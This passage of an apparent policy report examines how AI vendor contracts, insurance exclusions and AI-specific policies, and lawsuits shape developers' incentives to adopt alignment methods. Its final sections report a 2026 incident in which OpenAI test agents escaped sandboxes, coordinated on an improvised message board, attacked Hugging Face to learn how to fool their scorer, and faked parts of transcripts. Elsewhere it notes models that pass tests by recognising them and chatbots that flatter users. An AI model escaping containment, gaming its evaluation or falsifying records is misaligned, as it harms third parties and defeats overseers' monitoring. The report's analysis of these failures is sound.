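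Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want each conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, with automatic monitoring between full reviews. If developers choose and pay their auditors, a lenient auditor may also win more work than a strict one. Proposed remedies include standard contracts that stop developers from shopping around, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

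Unlike ordinary product testing, an audit of the whole company would cover models that the developer uses only internally, which have no customers to complain about them. A bank that required such an audit before buying a chatbot would therefore put some pressure on the developer to be careful with models the bank never uses. Governments could add to this pressure by requiring audits for their own purchases, and insurers could do so by making audits a condition of cover.

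The effect of this pressure depends on how much of a developer's revenue comes from buyers who ask for audits. In the earlier example with a margin of 50 cents on the dollar, adopting the method was profitable only if more than 10% of revenue was at stake. Suppose half of all business spending on AI goes to buyers who insist on an audit of the method. A developer that earns 80% of its revenue from businesses then has 40% at stake and will adopt the method. If it earns only 10% from businesses, it has 5% at stake and will not adopt the method unless consumers, courts or regulators add enough pressure.

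## What AI vendors promise to pay for in their contracts

When a business buys access to an AI model, its contract with the vendor, usually the model's developer, divides future losses between them. In an indemnity, the vendor promises to pay if somebody else sues the customer. A liability cap limits what the customer can recover from the vendor for its own losses, and a disclaimer cancels promises about quality that the law would otherwise add to the sale. These clauses show which failures the vendor has agreed to pay for, regardless of how it advertises its agents' reliability.

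### How copyright protection became standard

In 2023 many businesses worried that they would be sued if a chatbot or image generator they used copied somebody's protected work. Adobe and Shutterstock, which sell images and design tools, were among the first to offer indemnities. On 7 September, Microsoft (2023) promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over what the assistants produced, and to pay any judgment or settlement. Its president, Brad Smith, said that because Microsoft charged for the product, "we should make this our problem" if using it caused legal trouble (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft announces Copilot Copyright Commitment*, 2023).

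IBM and Google followed within about five weeks. OpenAI's *Business Terms* of 14 November included an indemnity that expressly covered the data used to train its models. Later that month, Amazon announced an uncapped indemnity for the output of its own AI services. Anthropic's took effect on 1 January 2024, according to Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* adds that these promises generally excluded users of free versions.

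Within four months of Microsoft's announcement, every large American vendor was offering businesses much the same protection, though no law had required it. This is the closest the AI market has come to what the optimists predict. But an indemnity is unusually easy to copy. A rival's lawyers can draft one in days, it costs nothing until somebody sues, and a buyer's lawyers can compare it with others before signing. Vendors were also already defending lawsuits over the same models, so covering their customers added less risk than it might seem. An alignment method may be slow and expensive to adopt, and buyers can't see whether a developer has applied it.

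Smaller vendors have been slower to follow. According to an unsigned online summary, TermScout, which compares contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre found in March 2025 that only 33% of AI vendors offered an intellectual property indemnity as standard, while 88% capped their own liability. Vendors can also narrow their promises. By May 2025, the indemnity clause in OpenAI's main agreement no longer mentioned training data.

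### The terms in 2026

The main documents are Google Cloud's service terms, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. The dates in the table show when each set of terms was current. OpenAI's cap comes from a separate agreement dated January 2026, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

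| Vendor and date | Who has cover | Claims covered | What ends the cover | Cap on the customer's other losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, July 2026 | Paying users of listed services | Intellectual property claims over output or training data | For output, disabling or disregarding filters or instructions | Set by the main contract, but at most $25,000 for pre-release products |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Users of its API and its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans | Intellectual property claims over output | Disabling, ignoring or not using safety features | 12 months' payments |
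| Anthropic, November 2026 | Paying business customers | Intellectual property claims over output or training data | Breaking the contract or the law | 12 months' fees |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | Commercial customers | Intellectual property claims over output | Leaving out a required safeguard | Set by the main contract |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic applies its cap to the indemnity, so in principle each has accepted an unlimited risk. Copyright claims can be expensive. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books, and in June 2025 a judge found that training on books was lawful but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and the court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so damages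 at trial could in theory have reached about $72 billion.

The settlement covered Anthropic's own conduct, not a customer's, and left open claims over its models' output. A single customer's claim would usually be far smaller. If a marketing department published text copied from ten books, the maximum would be $1.5 million, and a thousand such claims would equal the $1.5 billion settlement. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight days.

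### Safeguards as a condition of cover

Microsoft's original promise applied only if customers used the filters built into its products. Its later conditions are the most detailed of any of these vendors'. A customer that builds its own product on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test the product for copied material, deal with any significant copying and keep a report of the results. If the product writes text or code, the customer must also switch on filters that detect protected material and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Microsoft usually gives customers six months to adopt a new requirement. A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must show that it complied with all the requirements.

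Fire insurers did something similar when they lowered premiums for buildings with sprinklers. The six-month rule would suit AI because its safeguards change quickly. By adding a new safety practice to its list, a vendor could give thousands of customers a reason to adopt it before any legislature acts.

The weakness is that Microsoft checks compliance only after a claim, so a company that misconfigured its filter may not find out until it is being sued. A boiler inspector, by contrast, could find a crack before the boiler exploded. Directions on Microsoft (2023) quoted an analyst who thought the conditions could become a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft. OpenAI's wording is broader, because a customer can lose its cover by failing to use a relevant safety feature, perhaps one it had never noticed.

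These conditions also bind the customer, whereas an alignment method has to be applied by the developer. A large customer could refuse to sign unless the developer promised that it had used the method in full. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement included a warranty that its services would match their documentation in all important respects, which could serve the same purpose if the documentation described the method. A customer could then claim compensation from a developer that had skipped part of it. The agreement capped most claims at 12 months' payments but made an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so the cap might not have protected a developer that knowingly lied about its training.

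### Agents, injuries and strangers

None of the Google, OpenAI or Anthropic terms in the table includes a promise to pay for harm done by an agent. Google makes the customer "solely responsible" for what an agent does and for supervising it. Google also says that an agent's actions are not "Generated Output", the only output its copyright indemnity covers. Google may therefore have to pay if an agent writes an infringing article, but probably won't if the agent copies a protected database while carrying out a task.

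Vendors extended their terms to agents in 2026, but in their own favour. ConductAtlas recorded on 30 September that OpenAI had added a clause on agents, including a new kind called "dots". The clause makes customers responsible for the agents' actions and purchases, and requires customers to give them clear instructions and suitable limits. On 12 October, Google extended its acceptable-use rules to agents. ConductAtlas reports that the indemnity clause now also covers breaches involving agents, which appears to mean that customers must pay Google's costs if they break those rules and somebody sues Google.

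Vendors offer the least cover for their newest products. Google and OpenAI give no indemnity for pre-release services, and Google's $25,000 limit would apply if an experimental agent destroyed a customer's records. A vendor that keeps a powerful agent in "preview" for months therefore owes its customers very little while it knows least about how the agent behaves. Google also disclaims liability for open-weight models that customers run on its cloud under separate licences.

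The contracts mostly leave it to customers to avoid causing physical injury. Google forbids clinical use of its generative AI, and OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A hospital that used them that way and harmed a patient could expect little help from either company. But the patient never signed the contract, so the liability cap doesn't limit what the patient can claim from the developer.

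The contract may still determine who ultimately pays. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer had to reimburse OpenAI, with no cap, for claims related to any application it had built. A start-up whose agent injured a stranger could therefore owe OpenAI the damages that a court had ordered OpenAI to pay. If the start-up could not pay, OpenAI would bear the loss. OpenAI would have much less reason to prevent the injury if the customer were a bank that could reimburse it.

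### One customer, two losses

Suppose an online marketplace that pays Anthropic $600,000 a year publishes a buying guide written by Claude, Anthropic's model. A magazine sues because several pages closely match its articles. The court awards the magazine $2 million, and the defence costs another $500,000. If the marketplace kept to the contract terms and had no reason to suspect the copying, Anthropic pays the whole $2.5 million, more than four times the annual fee.

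A month later the marketplace tells an agent running on Claude to delete old records, and the agent deletes current orders as well. The marketplace loses $5 million in profits, spends $1 million repairing its systems and owes $2 million to merchants who sold through its site. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not guarantee that it is free of errors, so the marketplace may have no claim. If it does, the terms exclude lost profits and data and cap the rest at $600,000. The marketplace therefore bears at least $7.4 million of the $8 million.

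The merchants could try suing Anthropic directly. But Anthropic's customers must cover claims against it that relate to their inputs, and an instruction to clear out old records is an input. So Anthropic could argue that the marketplace owes it whatever the merchants win, again without a cap.

Any dispute between Anthropic and the marketplace would go to arbitration, which is usually private. OpenAI's customers have agreed to arbitration too. Other buyers may therefore never learn why the agent failed, which would give them less reason to look for a better-aligned model.

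The cap greatly weakens Anthropic's legal incentive to prevent such errors. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers like this one, each with a 1% chance of the same accident each year. Expected losses are $80 million a year, of which the vendor owes its customers at most $6 million. An alignment method that costs $20 million a year and cuts the risk to 0.1% would prevent $72 million of expected losses but save the vendor only $5.4 million in payments to customers.

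The customers would get the other $66.6 million of savings, or $66,600 each. If they can tell that the vendor uses the method, they should be willing to pay the extra $20,000 each that it costs. The cap therefore shifts most of the vendor's incentive to use the method from damages (L in the inequality) to sales (R).

### Why vendors cover copying but not agents

When vendors promised in 2023 to cover copyright claims, no American court had decided whether training generative AI on copyrighted work was lawful, so they could hardly have priced the uncapped risk they were accepting. They may have covered copyright anyway because they could estimate some of the risk. The law sets a range of damages for each work, and a developer can test how often its model reproduces known text.

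The contract details fit better with the idea that vendors cover what they can control. Google applies its filter condition to output, which customers influence, but not to training data, which they don't. Anthropic excludes patented inventions that appear in output, which a filter for copied text wouldn't detect. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all exclude trademark claims over a customer's use of output in trade. OpenAI also excludes Prompt-to-Voice, a feature ConductAtlas first recorded in October 2026. It lets customers create synthetic voices and could let them imitate a real person. A simpler explanation is that buyers pressed for copyright cover hard enough to delay sales, and have not yet done the same for agents.

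If control is what matters, a proven alignment method could change what vendors are willing to cover. At present an agent's mistake may come from the model, a careless instruction or access the customer should not have granted. A developer that had removed most of the mistakes that come from the model could offer to pay when an agent acts against its instructions, provided the customer had set sensible limits. In the marketplace example, full cover would cost a developer without the method about $80,000 per customer each year, or 13% of the fee, compared with $8,000 for a developer with it. Developers without the method would find that guarantee expensive to match, and buyers could compare it as easily as they compared copyright indemnities in 2023.

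The vendor and the customer would still argue over whether the agent had disobeyed or had followed a bad instruction, and the vendor would hold much of the evidence. Agents could also fail at many customers at once, whereas copyright claims over output tend to come one customer at a time. A single faulty update could delete records at all 1,000 businesses in the same week and cost $8 billion. A developer would probably want to cap what it promised to pay, or have an insurer back the promise.

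## What insurers now cover, exclude and require

Until recently, a business whose AI caused an accident could often claim on a policy that didn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. A general liability policy covers injuries and damage the business causes, and if it has no clause about AI, it may pay whether an employee or a chatbot gave the advice that caused the harm. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

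Silent cover gives nobody a reason to choose an aligned model, because an insurer that hasn't asked which model a business uses charges careful and careless customers the same and pays for the damage either way. Many insurers may also have underestimated the risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

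*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to cyber insurance 20 years ago, when insurers were paying for hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies. Insurers also fear that one AI mistake could lead to many claims. For example, a badly calibrated camera system on a production line could pass thousands of faulty units before anyone noticed.

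### The three exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the analytics company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. Since January 2026 it has offered them three optional exclusions:

| Form | Cover it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
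| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms share a definition of generative AI, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. They define it as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video or code. This includes every leading chatbot and the agents built on them. It might also include the camera system on the production line, if a court decided that accepting or rejecting a part was a "response".

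The words "arising out of" widen the exclusions further. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay.

Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion that W. R. Berkley introduced for policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI, and even claims that the policyholder failed to spot someone else's AI-generated content. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) quotes a clause that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of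 generative AI, but notes that policyholders can often negotiate.

These exclusions apply to aligned and unaligned models alike, so a company that switched to a model built with a proven method would not regain cover. The exclusions may still help the optimists' case indirectly, because a business that has to pay for its AI's accidents has more reason to choose a reliable model. But if the business is too small to pay, strangers it injures lose the compensation an insurer would have paid.

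The ISO forms also don't affect cover for many agent failures. General liability insurance mainly covers physical harm and claims such as defamation, so a company whose agent deletes company records would normally look to its cyber or technology errors policy. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now, but warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, which may leave some losses not covered by any policy.

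### Filings and policies sold

American insurers usually file new wording with state regulators before they use it. In the newest count, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force, so insurers could already use the wording. But filing one form in 49 states and the District of Columbia creates 50 records, so the total is equivalent to only about 80 such nationwide filings.

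Several of the largest insurers are among the filers. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. The title's claim about thousands of policies goes further than the article's evidence, which is the same count of filings.

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher says the exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described a market where most insurers'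 wording did not mention AI.

Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions, because a business that uses AI every day will prefer an insurer that covers it. Brokers are resisting exclusions too. John Doyle, the head of Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

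### Policies that do cover AI

In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for insurance made for AI. The policies on sale differ mainly in how closely the insurer examines the AI before covering it.

Testudo, which sells through Lloyd's, inspects its customers least. Its policy covers injuries, property damage, leaked data, copyright claims and other people's financial losses from AI errors. Big "I" reports that Testudo promises no "invasive, time-consuming audits" and will not insure AI developers or companies that customise models. Testudo monitors AI lawsuits, which may help it set a price for the average customer but not tell an aligned model from an unaligned one. Cyber insurers also traded scrutiny for convenience when they relied on questionnaires.

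The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. Its staff study a model's test results, estimate how often the model will fall short of an agreed standard, and set the premium accordingly. Armilla, a Canadian company that also sells through Lloyd's, assesses models before insuring them and has offered coverage of up to $25 million. Its policies can pay out if a model's accuracy drops well below its initial level, such as from 95% to 85%. Hartford Steam Boiler, now part of Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in 2026.

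The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An independent auditor checks a company's controls, and testers try to make its AI agent misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter. AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million.

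AIUC employs Trout and sells what it recommends, so it gains if businesses come to see certification as necessary. A lenient standard would also attract customers before it led to claims. AIUC-1 tests the finished agent but doesn't examine the developer's training records, which would be better evidence of whether the developer used a proven alignment method.

Better test results should lower the premium, and Munich Re's approach depends on this. But insurers quote for these policies individually, so outsiders can't see how large the discount is. Suppose a business wants $25 million of cover and has a 2% yearly chance of a claim for the full amount. An insurer that expects to pay out half its premiums in claims would charge $1 million. If a proven method cut the chance to 0.2%, the premium would fall to $100,000.

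Saving $900,000 could easily lead a business to choose one model over another at a similar price, but it would do little to persuade a developer to accept a $50 million alignment tax unless several dozen customers made the same choice.

### The developers' own cover

AI developers have far less insurance than they might need. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

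Anthropic warned in its October 2026 stock market filing that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

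Companies list many remote dangers in IPO filings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning in Anthropic's filing is weak evidence of how likely an AI disaster is. But cover does fall short. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

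If a developer had $300 million of cover that applied to every kind of loss, it would pay for the following shares of some losses discussed earlier:

| Loss | Size | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes one marketplace's records | $8 million | All |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| A faulty update deletes records at 1,000 businesses | $8 billion | About 4% |
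| Ball's imagined cyberattack | $5 trillion | 0.006% |

An insurer with a $300 million limit would pay out the full amount for each of the last three losses, so it has little reason to care whether a developer has prevented the worst of them or only made it smaller. Trout thought commercial insurers could put together $20 billion for one company, but even that would cover just 0.4% of Ball's cyberattack.

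### A plan for insuring agents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a way to raise these limits. Its authors include people from insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim. They think businesses could buy cover for AI agents with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperated on eight tasks:

- pooling data on incidents
- modelling catastrophes
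- setting standards
- agreeing on policy wording
- testing systems before insuring them
- using the results to set prices
- monitoring customers afterwards
- investigating what went wrong after a claim

Insurers normally start with low limits and raise them as they learn from claims. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI, because the length of tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the agents on sale at the end of a three-year claims record could complete tasks about 500 times as long as those at the start could. Trout and colleagues would rather test current systems repeatedly and use the scores in place of past losses.

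The eight tasks depend on one another. For example, an insurer that excludes faults in the underlying model needs logs to determine whether the model or the customer caused the loss, and a standard could require those logs. Cooperation is also hard to start because sharing data helps an insurer's competitors. Under the plan, governments would therefore require companies to report severe incidents, which is a significant concession from people who favour a market solution.

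Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from such failures for now. That would protect the insurers, but it would weaken the pressure to adopt an alignment method, because misalignment is one of these faults. A bank's insurer that excluded it would have no financial reason to ask how the developer had aligned the model. Insurers could restore the cover for models built with a proven method, which would give the bank a reason to insist on one.

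### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. For larger disasters, they suggest exploring a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support.

Trout thinks a mutual is unlikely to form unless the law requires developers to insure against catastrophes. He thinks this narrow mandate would work best if the law also made one party liable for a catastrophe regardless of fault, as nuclear law does with power station operators. The insurer then knows whose precautions to inspect, and the liable company can't expect a supplier to pay instead. Under such a mandate, a mutual could make a proven method a condition of membership, and an excluded developer would have nowhere else to buy the cover it needed.

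AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds, where investors would put money into a fund to pay for the damage, so a mutual would not be necessary. The trigger for a payout could be a court ruling, total losses across the industry, or a measurable event such as an AI gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of resources. A bond triggered by a measurable event would pay quickly and could make developers bear a cost for loss of control before anyone sued.

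AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand 10–14% a year in return, enough to cover that loss plus four to six times as much again for taking an uncertain risk. At that rate, five developers paying $10 million each could support a fund of roughly $350–500 million, which regulation and growing confidence might expand to $3–5 billion.

An independent safety index would set each developer's payments. If a proven method cut expected losses from 2% to 0.2%, and investors still wanted five times the expected loss on top of the loss itself, the yearly payment would fall from 12% of the fund to 1.2%. A developer responsible for $100 million of the fund would save $10.8 million a year, much less than the cost of a $50 million method. A developer responsible for $1 billion would save $108 million a year, enough to make adoption worthwhile. The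 bonds would give developers little reason to adopt an expensive method until the bonds reached their hoped-for size.

Even a $5 billion fund would leave the largest disasters to governments. Congress agreed in 2002 to share insurers' losses from terrorism, which many had stopped covering after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI in place before a disaster happens. They warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew. Government backing would encourage adoption of a proven alignment method only if the government charged for it according to risk or made using the method a condition of receiving it.

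### Would a proven method make advanced AI insurable?

Insurers would still have no long record of losses, but a proven method would make test results a much better substitute. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, an insurer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

3 / n

An insurer would need about 300,000 successful tests to show that an agent deletes the wrong records less than once in 100,000 tasks, and software can run that many cheaply. At present, a deceptive model might pass by recognising that it is being tested. If the system were aligned, the insurer could reliably base a premium on the results, provided the tests resembled the work.

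This approach fails for rare catastrophes, because showing that a system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year would take about 30,000 system-years without one. Insurers would instead have to rely on experts' understanding of why the method works, as nuclear insurers rely on engineers. They could probably offer some cover, but would charge extra for the uncertainty and keep limits low.

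If every developer used the method, the average risk could fall greatly, but insurers would face a new problem. If the method failed on a new generation of models, the developers' models might all fail together. Insurers can use everyone's premiums to pay for a few customers' losses, but not for a loss that hits nearly all of their customers in the same month, so the worst case could stay too large to insure.

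Alignment would not prevent many of the claims that insurers already face. A Gallagher study, reported in Insurance Journal, found that the number of AI lawsuits more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over matters such as privacy and the misuse of personal data 10.2%. Many such disputes concern how a developer built its model or what a user did with it, and would arise even if the model followed its instructions exactly. Insurers might therefore keep their broad exclusions even after a method was proven, unless they were willing to write separate cover for the accidents it prevents.

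## What lawsuits and legislation have done so far

Insurers can exclude AI accidents from their policies, but the people harmed can still sue. Most of the best-known suits so far concern customers or their families and involve chatbots that were too agreeable. One suit involves AI agents that attacked a company, which was not a customer of the agents' developer.

### Chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users chat with fictional characters. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. She claimed that the app was defectively designed and that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn families of the danger.

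In May 2025 a federal judge let most of these claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The product ruling was a significant win for Garcia because product liability law applies only to products. But one trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided what a reasonably safe chatbot would have done. Other developers learned that a court might let such a suit proceed, but not which precautions would protect them.

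Character Technologies announced new safety features within a day of Garcia's suit, so it had probably been preparing them beforehand. A year later it made a much larger change and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then other families had sued, regulators were asking questions and two senators had just proposed banning AI companions for minors. Garcia's suit helped to start this pressure, but it's impossible to say whether the suit alone would have led the company to make the larger change.

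Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI for strict product liability and negligence in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to beat a rival. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused the product. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

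On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and said it would introduce parental controls, which it did about a month later. The timing suggests that the suit at least sped up the controls. But OpenAI also wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, which their offices were reviewing. The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reports that they met OpenAI's lawyers and wrote to the company about children's safety. By late September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI may have worried more about the two attorneys general than about damages.

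These suits do suggest that liability can push developers to fix faults that customers' preferences would leave in place. People in the flattery experiments preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, so a developer that followed their ratings would have kept the flattery, but a lawsuit over it gives the developer a financial reason to remove it.

### The states' suits over chatbots

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices among the suit's ten counts. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. That could affect executives' decisions, because shareholders normally pay a company's damages.

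In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model. It had introduced parental controls a year earlier, so these suits can't have caused them.

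A proven alignment method would address only some of these claims. Florida's complaint also cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University, and alignment alone doesn't prevent such misuse.

### The Hugging Face case

The nearest thing to a lawsuit over loss of control began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. Hundreds of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

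OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

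Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. Agents also faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, although they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The attack was an alignment failure because nobody at OpenAI wanted it. It closely resembles Trout's example of a model still in testing that commits cybercrimes, though it did far less damage. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face.

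OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 17 July it even contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had affected its own data. The order of events matters for judging what the law achieved:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and the internet without permission |
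| 5 July | OpenAI treats an outage caused by agents as a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible |
| 3 August | Fifteen states demand an explanation |
| Mid-August | OpenAI says it will slow the development of its models |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
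| September | California announces a formal investigation |
| 16 November | California sues |

### The precaution California says OpenAI left out

California's central allegation is that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes" them during training and experiments.

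OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), largely supports the factual part of this. OpenAI says it already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and that they covered many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the same test.

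OpenAI had a reason to leave out the second precaution, since it wanted to know what the models could do without restraints. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which doesn't stop a model from showing its full ability, so California's case is strongest there. OpenAI can reply that its estimate comes from a later system, which it had improved with knowledge of this attack, and that the July version might have done worse. But its staff had seen warning signs in May.

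The shipowners in *The T.J. Hooper* had not supplied working radios. OpenAI's position was weaker, like that of an owner who had fitted good radios to most of the fleet but sent one tug out without any. It had put the most protection where customers would use the model and less where only strangers were at risk, as the economic theory predicts. A developer could likewise apply an alignment method to its products and leave its research models unaligned.

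An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory had identified. Industry practice may give that defence some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If California were suing for negligence, a judge could find the whole industry careless under *The T.J. Hooper*.

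California, however, claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its precautions, and that its testing is a public nuisance. It does not claim negligence. The unfair competition claim would be useful against a developer that advertised a proven method and secretly left out the expensive parts, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. The nuisance claim lets the state ask a court to reduce a future danger without proving that anybody has suffered a large loss, which is roughly what Weil's punitive damages are meant to do.

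The money at stake is hard to estimate because it depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had disclosed only 27 incidents. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000 for the two defendants. Counting each misleading statement could produce far more. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties, based on a similar count, against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh.

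A court order could matter more than the penalties because a judge could require specific precautions in internal tests, which customers don't see. The case is still at its first stage. California defendants normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's answer was not yet due in early December.

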